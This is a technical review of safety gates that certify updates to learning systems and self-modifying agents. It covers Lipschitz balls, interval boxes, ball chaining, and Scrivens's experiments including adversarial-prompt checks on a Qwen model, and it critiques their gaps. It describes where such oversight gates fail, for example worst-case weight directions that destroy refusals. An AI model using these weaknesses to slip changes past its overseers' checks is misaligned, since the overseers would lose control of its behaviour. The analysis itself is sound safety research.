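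In one example, a network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task, and the operator required later training to preserve at least 95% of that accuracy. This guaranteed that accuracy on the first task would never fall below about 90.5%. The guaranteed minimum can be far lower than the actual accuracy. When the operator required training to preserve only 5% of the original accuracy, the network still kept more than 90% accuracy on the first task throughout training.

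Wołczyk and colleagues calculated these guarantees on the training examples, so accuracy on new examples could be lower. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues correct for this by adding an allowance for sampling error. With N test examples and a permitted error probability η, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of

√(ln(1/η)/(2N))

With 10,000 examples and η = 5%, the allowance is 1.2 percentage points, so certifying 90% accuracy requires a worst-case accuracy of at least 91.2% on the sample. With 1,000 examples, the allowance is 3.9 points.

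A single correction can cover every candidate in the box, including those the proposer has not yet produced. For each example, interval propagation gives the worst result that any weights in the box could produce, and the correction is applied to the average of these results. The test examples must not be used to train the network or choose the box. The guarantee is probabilistic, like a statistical gate's, and holds only while new examples come from the same distribution as the test examples. The robot's ball needs no such correction because its specification covers a fixed list of 100 routes.

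Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs for a small network to learn in turn. When the network had to distinguish all the digits seen so far, its average accuracy was competitive with what methods that offer no guarantee achieve. The method's certificates were also less prone than InterContiNet's to collapse, where the permitted ranges become too narrow for further learning. Calculating a box took about 13 seconds, compared with 52 for InterContiNet.

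Protecting the old task can limit how well the network learns the new one. In a two-task version of this test, accuracy on the second task averaged only 20% inside a standard box. It rose to about 39% when the researchers fixed the 5% of weights most important to the first task and let the optimiser widen the ranges of the rest. With sample data from the second task, which an operator often won't have in advance, they could identify the weights it would need and fix the other 82.5%. This raised accuracy to about 73%.

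For Split-CIFAR, a similar series of tasks with colour photographs, the researchers trained a larger network, ResNet18, on the first task, then updated and certified only its final classifier. When every task was to tell animals from vehicles, the method was more accurate than the alternatives, but its guaranteed accuracy was lower than their actual accuracy. Learning to distinguish a growing set of classes remained very difficult for every method.

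### Why the guarantees stop at the last layer

Interval propagation gives looser bounds in deeper networks because it doesn't track which values rise and fall together. Suppose one layer makes two copies of a value between 0.8 and 1.2, and a later layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but the calculated range is −0.4 to 0.4. Deep networks combine related values at every layer, so the excess width builds up.

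Uncertainty in early layers passes through more of these steps, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the optimiser to give most of the room for change to the last layers and almost none to the early ones. Other methods calculate tighter ranges but take more computation.

In their language experiments, they avoided the problem by changing only one layer. They took five models that turn text into lists of numbers, froze them, and trained a linear layer on top to recognise hate speech. They then certified a box for this layer and updated it on five other hate speech datasets. The updated classifiers performed about as well as an uncertified baseline in some cases and slightly worse in others. The certificates often guaranteed that the classifiers would keep substantial accuracy on the original dataset. A similar experiment with sentiment analysis in several languages also produced non-trivial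 guarantees.

With a single linear layer, interval propagation is exact for each example. The certificate is still somewhat loose because it adds up the worst case for each example, even though different examples may have different worst-case weights. The language model itself never changes in these experiments, so they don't show that changes to its reasoning or refusals could be certified.

Methods that do change the model's weights usually offer weaker assurances. *CSULoRA* (2026) describes how fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the data are harmless, and reviews several attempts to prevent this. For example, AlignGuard-LoRA restrains the model's drift away from safe behaviour during training, and SafeMERGE merges some layers of the fine-tuned model with those of a safer one. Such methods can reduce the damage on average, but that doesn't establish a limit on the worst case.

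A valid ball or box would also cover deliberate attacks on the weights that stay inside it. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) uses a Lipschitz constant for the weights to study the opposite problem, finding the smallest change that can break a network's behaviour.

### Certifying an agent's choices

An agent's actions determine which situations it meets next, so changing its weights can also change which situations it must handle safely. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) solves this for small simulated worlds by listing every state in which at least one action is dangerous. Its specification requires the agent to choose a safe action in every one of these states, including those it doesn't currently visit.

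The agent gives each action a probability and takes the most probable one. If a state has k safe actions and their combined probability exceeds k/(k + 1), the most probable action must be safe. If an unsafe action were the most probable, with probability q, each safe action would have a probability of at most q, so their total would be at most kq. The total would also be at most 1 − q, and together these two limits mean it can't exceed k/(k + 1). With three safe actions, for example, a combined probability above 75% is enough.

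This condition changes smoothly with the weights, so the same optimiser can search for a box in which it always holds. Some safe agents fail it, because an agent's most likely action can be safe even when its safe actions don't have such a high combined probability.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid without falling into holes. They trained an agent on one arrangement of holes, retrained it on another, and tested it again on the first. They repeated this ten times for each training method. Elastic weight consolidation, a common method, penalises changes to weights important for the earlier task but sets no fixed limit on them.

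| Training on the new arrangement | Dangerous states handled safely on the old one | Fully safe runs on the old one | Success on the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Certified box | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The unrestricted agent chose safely in most dangerous states, but while crossing it almost always reached one where it chose unsafely. In a second game, agents trained without a certified box chose safely in 93% of the dangerous states on average, and all their runs were safe. Testing only those runs would have missed the unsafe choices in states the agents hadn't visited.

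The proof guarantees that the agent stays safe on the old arrangement of holes, but it does not cover the new one. It also requires a finite list of states, at least one safe action in each, and an agent that always takes its most probable action. On an 8-by-8 grid, the agent remained safe on the old arrangement but did slightly worse on the new one.

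## What happened when the two kinds of gate were tested side by side?

In Scrivens's companion study, every classifier accepted unsafe candidates, while the ball gate accepted none in the main tests. But the two kinds of gate were never tested on the same candidates. On the robot task, the classifiers were given random changes about 30 times as large as those the ball gate accepted. At the ball gate's step size, a gate that accepted everything would probably have scored just as well. Scrivens also tested the ball gate on a large language model, which failed the safety check at the end of one of its two runs.

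### Classifiers on simulated machines

Most of the classifiers were tested on the robot from the first section, whose network of 240 weights must steer it around three obstacles. Scrivens counts 18 set-ups, of which three are gates designed for this task and fifteen are standard classifiers trained on 1,000 labelled candidates. Their inputs were the 13 summary features, all 240 weights, or both. The count leaves out five more classifiers trained on 300 examples.

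Three further tasks come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use for robot controllers. Reacher is a jointed arm, Swimmer is a three-link swimmer, and HalfCheetah is a running robot. "Safe" in these tasks means reaching a minimum score, such as an average reward of at least 30 for Swimmer. Scrivens trained five classifiers for each task.

The table gives some typical results. The ratio is the classifier's acceptance rate for safe candidates divided by its acceptance rate for unsafe ones, so 1 is no better than chance. It is a better guide than the sums because the tests differed in length.

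| Classifier | Task | Sum of δₙ | Sum of TPRₙ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 200 examples | Robot | 184 | 210 | 1.14 |
| Linear support vector machine, 300 examples | Robot | 53 | 85 | 1.60 |
| Deep network, 1,000 examples | Robot | 52 | 66 | 1.27 |
| Nearest neighbours, 1,000 examples | Robot | 70 | 73 | 1.04 |
| Logistic regression | Reacher | 46 | 65 | 1.41 |
| Logistic regression | Swimmer | 81 | 91 | 1.12 |
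| Logistic regression | HalfCheetah | 173 | 166 | 0.96 |

The highest ratio any trained classifier reached on these four tasks was 1.60. That classifier labelled only 59% of its training examples correctly, while the deep network labelled all of them correctly. On HalfCheetah, all five classifiers did slightly worse than chance. Scrivens repeated the main ball tests with five random seeds but does not report doing the same for the classifiers, so small differences between them may be luck.

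The other two gates designed for the robot failed in different ways. The first retrained its network every 50 steps but rejected every candidate after step 42, which prevented further errors but also blocked any further improvement. The second combined a learned boundary with a control barrier function, a formula for how close a system is to danger. It accepted about 9% of unsafe candidates and only 5% of safe ones.

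Three gates based on safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents to earn rewards while respecting safety limits, did better, with ratios between 2.7 and 3.2. Methods from this field normally guide training, but Scrivens adapted three of them to accept or reject random changes after a partial simulation of each candidate. The gate modelled on constrained policy optimisation simulated five journeys of 100 time steps, about a sixth of a standard oracle check. Over 200 steps, its false acceptance rates added up to 17 and its true acceptance rates to 49. This fits the earlier finding that statistical gates can separate safe candidates from unsafe ones much better using fresh evidence on each candidate than using fixed features.

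This gate and the safety shield accepted no unsafe candidates when they had full access to the oracle. The third gate was based on Lyapunov methods, which limit how quickly a measure of danger can grow. It did worse with full access than with partial simulations, and Scrivens does not explain why.

### What counted as failing

Scrivens marks a classifier as failing if it does not meet the dual conditions. Almost all the classifiers used a fixed threshold, so their false acceptance rates stayed roughly constant. At any constant rate above zero, total risk grows without limit, so even a classifier that accepted only one in a million unsafe candidates would fail.

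Scrivens tested classifiers on synthetic data, drawing safe and unsafe candidates from two bell curves in 50 dimensions, with separations from 0.5 to 2.0. The table compares the best trained classifier with the best that any classifier could achieve at the same false acceptance rate, calculated with the formula from the first section. The last column is the Theorem 5 ceiling on total acceptances over 500 steps with a risk budget of 1.

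| Separation | δ | TPR | Best possible TPR | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.418 | 0.547 | 0.62 | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.284 | 0.653 | 0.67 | 15.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.220 | 0.778 | 0.77 | 42.0 |
| 2.0 | 0.185 | 0.864 | 0.87 | 95.0 |

From a separation of 1.0 upwards, the trained classifiers were about as good as any classifier can be, and they still failed.

Theorem 1 is about a gate that becomes stricter over time. To test it, one would choose a schedule such as δₙ = 0.1/n², raise the threshold at each step to meet it, and record how quickly the true acceptance rate falls. The companion study did not do this. Scrivens came closer in the theory paper, training four classifiers on synthetic data and setting each one to six different error levels at three separations. In all 72 cases, the true acceptance rate was between 52% and 94% of the bound C · δ^β. Since the bound is a theorem, only sampling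 error could have produced a rate above it.

The robot classifiers would probably have done badly in a proper test as well. The best of them accepted 26.5% of unsafe candidates and 42.5% of safe ones. If its scores followed bell curves, these rates imply a separation of about 0.44. With a risk budget of 1 over 200 steps, it could then accept only about three candidates on average, even if all 200 were safe.

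The synthetic comparison also gives the ball gate a score of 500, the number of steps, at every separation. Scrivens does not describe a ball for these data, and a figure caption calls the 500 a "capacity". No ball could have achieved this score without errors, because the bell curves overlap and every region contains some unsafe candidates. The ball's reported advantages, which range from 5 to 115 times, therefore compare a calculated ceiling with a score that no gate achieved.

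### The effect of step size

The ball gate accepted all 500 random changes with a standard deviation of 0.00033 per weight. Scrivens tested the classifiers on larger changes, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the ball gate would accept fewer than one in a million of that size.

In the theory paper, both kinds of gate face the same test because they receive candidates from the same distribution, but that was not true in these experiments. Scrivens never ran the classifiers at the smaller step size, where every candidate was inside the ball and therefore presumably safe. The result supports the claim that the ball contains only safe controllers, but it doesn't test whether the gate can tell safe candidates from unsafe ones, because the gate presumably received no unsafe ones.

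The 500 accepted changes must also have been made separately to the original controller, not on top of one another. Each had a length of about 0.0051. Independent random changes in 240 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so three in a row would typically move the network by 0.0051 × √3, or 0.0089. That is more than the ball's radius of 0.0073, yet all 500 passed. If each accepted candidate had become the incumbent, random changes of this size would have reached the edge of the ball after about two steps.

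The comparison with safe reinforcement learning has the same problem. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the ball accepted no changes. The same table lists 500 acceptances for the ball at the smaller step size, although according to an appendix, the comparison lasted only 200 steps. The 500 probably comes from the separate test described above. On HalfCheetah, the classifiers classified changes about nine times as long as the ball's radius.

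### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Testing both gates on a mixture of step sizes would be more informative than giving them the same single step size, because the ball gate rejects everything at the larger size and probably nothing is unsafe at the smaller one. Suppose half the candidates are small changes, all safe, and half are large changes, of which 19% are safe. The ball gate would accept 84% of the safe candidates and none of the unsafe ones. It would still reject every safe large change, and those might be the most useful.

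An operator would also want to know how much the system improves, which the number of accepted changes doesn't measure. If the benefit of a useful change is proportional to its length, 500 small changes are worth about as much as 17 large ones. In 500 steps at the larger size, the classifier trained on 200 examples would accept about 40 safe changes and about 150 unsafe ones. Scrivens does not report how much the robot's performance changed under any of the classifiers, so we can't compare the gains directly.

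The number of oracle calls matters because the main reason to use a gate is to avoid them. Scrivens reports that a ball check is about 20,000 times faster than an oracle check, but this leaves out the time needed to set up the ball. The set-up involved evaluating 5,000 random controllers to find one with a wide margin, then about 300 altered versions of it to estimate the Lipschitz constant. If each evaluation took as long as an oracle check, the set-up would take about 36 minutes.

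Running the oracle on all 500 candidates would take less than three and a half minutes. At the larger step size, it would accept all of the roughly 95 safe candidates and reject the rest. The ball would start to save time only after about 5,300 candidates, or after about 300 if the operator already had a controller with a wide margin. Labelling data for the classifiers took between 200 and 1,000 oracle calls, fewer than the full ball set-up. Estimating the constant alone takes about 300 evaluations, which is within that range.

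### GPT-2: safety as perplexity

Scrivens also tested the ball on two language models, changing only the small matrices that LoRA adds. For GPT-2, an early model with 124 million weights, LoRA added 147,456 trainable numbers. The model counted as safe if its perplexity on ordinary text stayed below 32.6, twice its value after fine-tuning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 16 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely next words.

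The margin m was 16.31 and the estimated Lipschitz constant L was 0.168, so the radius m/L was about 97, or about 19 times the length of the added weights. Scrivens capped the radius at half that length, or 2.53. All 50 random changes inside the capped ball were safe, and so were 92 of the 100 outside it.

These results raise doubts about the estimated constant. If it held everywhere, no change shorter than 97 could be unsafe. Scrivens says only that the eight unsafe changes were longer than 1.5 times the capped radius, which is about 3.8. If any of them was shorter than 97, the constant is wrong outside the cap.

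Inside the cap, perplexity rose by at most 0.05. The constant would allow a rise of 0.43 at the edge of the ball, about eight times as much, yet Scrivens takes the result as confirmation that the bound is tight. A model can predict ordinary text well and still give dangerous answers, so this is a test of the method, not of whether GPT-2 behaves safely.

### Qwen: safety as a pass rate

The second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 7.6 billion weights, and LoRA added about 1.26 million trainable numbers. Scrivens tested the gate on 200 real training steps. The oracle gave the model ten adversarial prompts, designed to draw out harmful answers, and counted how many it handled safely. If a training step stayed inside the current ball, the gate accepted it without calling the oracle. Otherwise, the oracle checked the model, and a model that passed became the centre of a new ball.

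Scrivens then repeated the run with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack.

| | 10 prompts | 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps accepted without an oracle call | 158 of 200 | 151 of 200 |
| Oracle calls | 42 | 49 |
| Oracle rejections | 0 | 20 |
| Final model | Safe, passing all prompts | Unsafe, passing 98% |

The first run used 42 oracle calls instead of 200. Scrivens estimates that this cut the time spent on them from about 100 minutes to 21, although another table lists the whole run as taking under 13 minutes.

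In that run, the model moved a total distance of 2.583, which Scrivens describes as 234 times the ball's radius of 0.0110. But this radius appears to limit each of the model's 28 layers separately, which would give the whole model a limit of 0.0110 × √28, or 0.058. The model travelled about 44 times that limit, or roughly once the limit for each oracle check.

The second run is harder to reconcile with a sound gate. Scrivens does not say whether the system undid the 20 rejected steps. If it did, every later model either passed the oracle or was inside a ball centred on one that had passed, and the final model could be unsafe only if the ball had accepted an unsafe candidate. If it did not, the system continued training from rejected models, so the gate was not controlling the loop.

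Scrivens concludes from the two runs that the method works the same way with any oracle, because the share of steps accepted without calling the oracle fell only from 79% to 75.5%. But the ball depends only on distance, and its radius apparently stayed the same in both runs. A stricter specification should reduce the margin, and therefore the radius.

The margin was also far too large. Scrivens calculated the radius as 1.0/90.59, where 1.0 is the margin and 90.59 is the estimated Lipschitz constant. A margin of 1.0 would allow the pass rate to fall from 100% almost to zero, yet the final model counted as unsafe at 98%. With 50 prompts, the margin can be at most 0.02, which reduces the radius from 0.0110 to 0.00022. At the learning rate used, a full training step can move each layer by about 0.0106. That is just within the original radius but about 48 times the corrected one, so nearly every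 step would need an oracle call.

### Why a pass rate has no Lipschitz constant

Correcting the margin would still leave a deeper problem, because no finite constant can bound how steeply the pass rate changes with the weights. A pass rate over 50 prompts can take only 51 values, so it changes in jumps of at least 0.02. Suppose the model starts failing one more prompt when a certain weight rises above 1. Between weights of 0.999 and 1.001, the pass rate changes by 0.02 over a distance of 0.002, a slope of 10. Between 0.999999 and 1.000001, the slope is 10,000. The slope grows without limit as the two points get closer.

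An estimate based on sampling would hide this. It is zero if no sample crosses a jump, and otherwise depends on how far apart the samples are. Scrivens does not say which quantity the constant of 90.59 describes. If it describes the pass rate, it can't be valid across a jump. If it describes something smoother, such as the model's numerical outputs, dividing a pass-rate margin by it doesn't give a safe distance.

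A pass rate also falls with little warning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, made random changes to the weights of four open models and measured how often the models refused harmful requests. Refusal rates stayed high while the changes were small, then dropped abruptly as the changes grew. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in several models, including the Qwen model that Scrivens used. They saw it when they scored answers as right or wrong, but performance changed smoothly when they used a score based on the probabilities the model assigned.

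One remedy is therefore to define safety by a continuous score, such as the probability of a refusal. Another is to add random noise to the weights and average the pass rate over the noisy models. Moving the weights slightly changes the distribution of noisy models only slightly, so the average can't jump even though each model's pass rate can. Chen and colleagues show that if the noise has standard deviation σ per weight, the average changes by at most 1/(σ√(2π)) per unit of distance the weights move. For σ = 0.003, this gives a valid Lipschitz constant of 133.

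They also use a stronger guarantee. If the average pass rate starts at p, then after the weights move a distance D it is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

For the Qwen model, they established an average of at least 90% on safety prompts with σ = 0.003. The formula then guarantees an average of at least 83% after the weights move by 0.001, 50% after 0.0038 and only 2% after 0.01. The shortest fine-tuning run they measured moved the weights by 0.071, where the guarantee is worthless. These distances cover all the model's weights, so we can't compare them directly with Scrivens's distances for the LoRA weights. The guarantee also applies to the average over noisy models, so an operator who deploys a single model needs a further argument.

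Actual behaviour is usually much better than this guarantee, because the guarantee has to cover the worst direction. Random noise with a total length of about 250 left Qwen's average pass rate at 90% or more. But when Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, a short move along the one they found destroyed all the abilities they measured. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also weakened refusals quickly while leaving other abilities intact. As with the robot's ball, tests with random changes could easily miss the directions that training might take.

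### Stated limits and replication

Scrivens acknowledges that the ball's guarantee covers only a fixed operating domain and, for language models, depends on estimated constants. He also acknowledges that the study did not consider proposers that deliberately look for unsafe candidates the gate would accept, and that the ten-prompt test validates the mechanism but does not establish that a deployed model would be safe. In reply to the objection about step size, Scrivens argues that a system can make up for small steps by following a gradient and by building a new ball whenever it reaches the edge of the old one.

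No one seems to have independently replicated the study or published a technical reply to it. Replication should take little computing, since Scrivens puts the total at two to three hours on one graphics processor. The study names a script for each experiment, but Scrivens's public record on the research repository Zenodo contains only a PDF. Anyone rebuilding the experiments from the text would have to resolve some contradictions. For example, the main results give the ball an acceptance rate of 100% at a step size of 0.00033, while an appendix gives about 50%. The chi-square formula in the previous section supports the first figure.

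## Can certified steps be chained without end?

A gate can accept certified steps indefinitely, but the system may not change or improve much. Every version accepted within one certified ball stays close to the original. An operator can go further by building a new ball around an accepted version, but must then rerun the resource-intensive safety check. Progress still stalls if the safety margin shrinks towards zero, as happened when Scrivens tried this on a robot arm working among obstacles.

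### What the verification escape counts

Under Theorem 2, which Scrivens calls the "verification escape", there is a verification gate with δₙ = 0 at every step whose TPRₙ values add up to infinity. The proof uses a single Lipschitz ball. If the proposer keeps making random changes to the original weights, each change has the same chance of landing inside the ball, so the expected number of acceptances grows in proportion to the number of steps. Scrivens puts that number at about 500,000 in a million steps, compared with 87 for the best classifier.

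All 500,000 accepted versions lie within radius r of the original. If the system's score can change by at most K per unit of distance, none of them can beat the original by more than K × r. The theorem's "unbounded utility" therefore refers to the number of acceptances, not the total improvement.

The calculation also assumes the proposer starts from the original weights every time. If it started from the last accepted candidate instead, the robot's network would reach the edge of the ball after about two random changes, and the gate would then accept fewer than one in 10,000 candidates. This rate never reaches zero, so the theorem's condition would still hold, but the weights would hardly change.

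A proposer that follows a gradient uses the space better. Scrivens ran a directed search inside one ball, and it gained an average of 2.95% in 200 steps. By then it had used 95% of the radius, the most the test allowed. Another million steps could all be accepted, but the search would still be confined to the same ball.

### How ball chaining works

To get beyond the first ball, Scrivens uses a procedure called ball chaining:

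1. Measure the safety margin of the current centre by simulating it across the operating domain.
2. Estimate the Lipschitz constant there, multiply it by 2.5 for caution, and divide the margin by the result to get the radius.
3. Take a fixed number of steps in directions that improve the score, accepting each one that stays within the radius.
4. Pick the accepted version with the best score.
5. Run the safety check on that version. If it passes with a margin above zero, make it the new centre and start again.

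Chaining steps can't extend the certified region without a new margin measurement. Suppose a centre has a margin of 0.5 and a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the radius is 0.05, and the system moves 0.04. Without another check, the operator knows only that the margin is still at least 0.5 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.1. That justifies a new radius of 0.01, which gives a ball entirely inside the old one. If a new check finds that the margin is 0.45, the new radius is 0.045 and the ball extends up to 0.035 beyond the old boundary.

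The distance test can therefore reduce the number of oracle checks but can't eliminate them. In the robot runs it may not have reduced them at all. Each ball covered 50 steps, which would have taken 50 oracle calls to check individually. If estimating the constant took about 300 evaluations at each link, as it did for the original robot ball, each ball required about six times as many evaluations as the checks it replaced. Deriving the constant mathematically could avoid these evaluations.

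On the Qwen language model, the number of accepted steps per oracle call rose from about 2 early in training to 7 later. Scrivens attributes the rise to shrinking gradients, which made the steps smaller, so more of them fit inside each ball.

Estimated constants also create a risk that builds up along the chain. If each new ball had an independent 2% chance of being invalid, a chain of 100 balls would have an 87% chance of containing at least one invalid ball. An endless chain would need error probabilities that fall quickly enough to have a finite sum, just as an endless series of classifier decisions does. Proved constants remove this problem as long as the verifier stays the same.

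### When the journey has a finite length

Each link moves the centre by less than the radius of its ball. By the triangle inequality, the system's distance from its starting point is therefore less than the sum of the radii so far. If the radii of an endless chain have a finite sum, the system always stays within that distance of its starting point.

The table compares two chains whose first radius is 0.1. In one, each radius is half the previous one. In the other, the radius of the k-th ball is 0.1/k.

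| Links | Maximum distance, halving radii | Maximum distance, radii of 0.1/k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1998 | 0.293 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.749 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 1.439 |

The radius can halve with each step when a system moves straight toward a safety boundary. Suppose the boundary is 0.2 away, the margin equals the remaining distance, and the Lipschitz constant is 2. The first radius is 0.2/2 = 0.1. After the system moves that far, the remaining distance is 0.1 and the next radius is 0.05. The chain keeps getting closer to the boundary without crossing it.

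If the margin never reaches zero but drops by about 63% with every further 0.1 of distance, radii fall roughly as 1/k. The system can then go any distance, but a distance of 2 would take about 272 million links. With one oracle check per link, at 410 milliseconds each, the checks would take three and a half years.

A radius can shrink because the margin shrinks or because the Lipschitz constant grows. If the radii have a finite sum, they fall to zero and the centres converge to a point. As long as the constant is bounded on every bounded region, it is bounded near that point, so the margin must fall to zero too. Keeping every margin above some minimum would therefore prevent a finite sum, but it wouldn't guarantee that the chain gets far from its start, since the chain could still turn back on itself.

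### Three chains of ten links

Scrivens tested ball chaining on the robot and on Reacher, the simulated arm, with and without obstacles. The table shows one run of each, with values from the first link to the tenth.

| System | Score or reward | Margin | Radius | Final distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with three obstacles | 0.197 → 0.213 | 0.357 → 0.050 | 0.050 → 0.007 | 0.120 |
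| Reacher, no obstacles | −11.9 → −8.7 | 2.88 → 5.61 | 0.074 → 0.780 | 1.430 |
| Reacher, two obstacles | −11.8 → −9.8 | 0.046 → 0.001 | 0.084 → 0.005 | 0.319 |

In the Reacher run without obstacles, the arm counted as safe if its average reward was at least −20. The search maximised the same reward, so improving performance also widened the safety margin. The growing margin, which Scrivens describes as remarkable, therefore follows largely from this definition of safety. The run doesn't show what happens when safety and performance conflict.

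They did conflict once Scrivens added obstacles to the arm's workspace. The radius roughly halved at each of the last five links, from 0.118 to 0.005, while the reward stayed at −9.8. If the radii had kept halving, all the later links together would have added only another 0.005, and the arm's controller could never have moved more than about 0.324 from its starting point, however long the chain. The robot showed the same trend, although its score was still rising slowly when the run ended.

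The estimated constants in the obstacle run also look unstable. Between the third and fourth links, the radius more than tripled even though the margin fell, so the estimated Lipschitz constant must have dropped by at least 70%. The controller may really have become less sensitive, or the sampled changes may have missed a sensitive direction.

Over five runs with obstacles, the average reward rose by 3.21. Scrivens reports that one run accepted 6 unsafe candidates in 400 checks and that the other four accepted none. Those counts average 1.2 per run, but Scrivens gives an average of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Both figures would fit if a second run had accepted one unsafe candidate.

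Scrivens lists shrinking margins as a limitation and expects them to approach zero when the search pushes towards a safety boundary. The study's summary still gives the utility of ball chaining as "unbounded". This is true of the number of accepted steps, because even a tiny ball can contain any number of tiny steps.

An operator could slow the decline by choosing each new centre for its margin as well as its score, or by refusing any centre with a margin below a set minimum. The balls would stay large enough to be useful, but the system would give up any improvements close to the boundary. It would stop improving once every better version within reach had too small a margin.

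### Each new task narrows the permitted region

Ball chaining can move beyond its first ball because the specification stays the same and the operator can recheck it at each new centre. When a network learns a series of tasks, each task adds a requirement, and the data needed to recheck earlier requirements may no longer be available.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues keep the weights in the overlap of every task's certified box. Adding a box cannot enlarge this overlap, so every later version of the network must lie inside the first task's box, however many tasks follow.

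InterContiNet, the method from *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, also centres each nested box on the new weights, so training can shrink the box even before the new task imposes its own accuracy requirement. Suppose a weight may vary between −1 and 1 and training moves it to 0.6. The widest range centred on 0.6 that fits inside the old one is 0.2 to 1, which is 60% narrower.

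Wołczyk and colleagues tested whether the shrinking boxes would eventually stop InterContiNet from learning. The boxes shrank faster when the operator demanded a higher guaranteed accuracy, but some room remained even at the strictest setting. The network could still learn new tasks at the end of a series of 20 image-recognition tasks. The researchers acknowledge that a very long series or a very deep network could reduce the box to zero volume, and that someone could design a dataset to destroy the network's ability to learn.

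With replay data (stored examples from earlier tasks), the verifier can look for a new box instead of relying on the old ones. Consider a network with two nonnegative weights. Task A requires w₁ + w₂ to be at most 2, and the largest box that guarantees this lets each weight vary from 0 to 1. Task B requires w₁ to be at least 1.2. No point in task A's box satisfies task B, so without task A's data the system cannot certify any weights for both tasks. But the weights w₁ = 1.4 and w₂ = 0.2 satisfy both. With examples from task A, the verifier could certify a joint box in which w₁ runs from 1.2 to 1.6 and w₂ from 0 to 0.4.

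Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues optimise one box against the requirements of all the tasks together. They tried stores of 1,000, 5,000 and 15,000 examples on the handwritten-digit tasks. In the hardest setting, where the network had to distinguish all the digits seen so far, the largest store gave better accuracy than A-GEM, a replay method with no guarantee. When the network was given the task each image came from, replay made little difference because accuracy was high without it.

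The operator must set aside some of the stored examples for the certificate. Replay also can't resolve a real conflict between tasks. A new task's requirement still can't enlarge the set of weights that satisfies every requirement, but that set may be much larger than the intersection of the old boxes.

Learning a series of tasks without forgetting any means finding weights that suit all of them. *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (2020) proves that an algorithm that always finds such weights will generally need a perfect memory of the earlier tasks, in a precise mathematical sense. The paper uses this result to explain why methods that store old examples usually outperform those that only restrain changes to the weights.

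### SafeOpt and the reachable set

Researchers in safe optimisation had already studied how far a certified region can expand. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a method for finding a good setting for a system without trying unsafe ones. One application was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice could cause pain.

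SafeOpt starts from at least one safe setting and assumes a known Lipschitz constant L. If a setting scores f and the safety threshold is h, every setting within a distance of (f − h)/L must also be safe. These settings form a Lipschitz ball with a margin of f − h. SafeOpt keeps all the balls it has found, so it can return to an earlier one and expand in another direction, while Scrivens's procedure follows a single path. Among the settings that might enlarge the safe set or turn out to be the best, SafeOpt next tests the one whose score is most uncertain.

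Measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt can estimate each score only to within an error ε. This reduces the radius to (f − h − ε)/L. Repeating the expansion until it adds nothing gives the reachable safe set. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm limited to this accuracy can certify a setting outside that set. They prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt tests only safe settings and, after a finite number of tests, finds one whose score is within ε of the best in the set.

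The best reachable setting may be much worse than the best safe one. Suppose every setting from 0 to 1 is safe, those between 1 and 1.2 are unsafe, and those above 1.2 are safe and much better. Starting from 0.5, SafeOpt can never cross the unsafe gap. Ball chaining can't either, because each valid ball contains only safe versions and overlaps the one before it. A gate that ran the oracle on every candidate could accept a jump across the gap.

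*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended SafeOpt to tune robot controllers, which makes it a close parallel to Scrivens's chains. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) expands the safe set using a statistical model's predictions, without needing a Lipschitz constant, but it still aims only for the best setting reachable from the safe starting point. Scrivens considers the ball's guarantee stronger than theirs because it isn't probabilistic, but on Reacher the guarantee depended on an estimated constant.

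### Distance and improvement

A system's weights can keep changing forever without the system improving. For example, a network might multiply a positive input by w₁ and then by w₂, with both weights starting at 1. If each step doubles w₁ and halves w₂, the weights keep moving away from their starting point but the output never changes.

A system can also keep improving forever without gaining much, if its gains shrink quickly enough. Reacher's reward consists only of penalties for effort and distance from the target, so it can't rise above zero. The run without obstacles ended at −8.7, so it could have gained at most another 8.7, even if its balls had kept growing forever.

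To keep making large gains, a system would eventually need a score without such a ceiling, which it could perhaps get by taking on new tasks. The operator would then have to extend the operating domain and check the old and new requirements together. If each requirement has its own margin, measured on the same scale, the joint margin is the smallest of them. Adding a task can therefore reduce the radius of the next ball but never increase it.

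## What can gates check when an agent rewrites its own code, tools and memory?

When an agent rewrites its own code, tools or memory, a gate can check what the new version does, but measuring the size of the change is almost useless. Proofs can rule out specific kinds of misbehaviour, whatever the language model inside the agent produces. A learned judge can detect harms that nobody wrote into a specification, but it misses some harmful changes. AI made proofs much easier to write in 2026, so defining "harmless" is now the harder problem.

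The certified regions in the previous sections rely on a limit to how much a small change in the weights can affect behaviour, but small changes to text have no such limit. If a refund tool contains the test "days <= 30", adding a zero makes it "days <= 300", and the agent will refund purchases from ten months ago. Deleting the word "not" from a remembered instruction reverses it. Renaming every variable in a program, however, changes most of its lines without changing its behaviour. A gate that limited the number of edited characters would accept the extra zero and reject the renaming.

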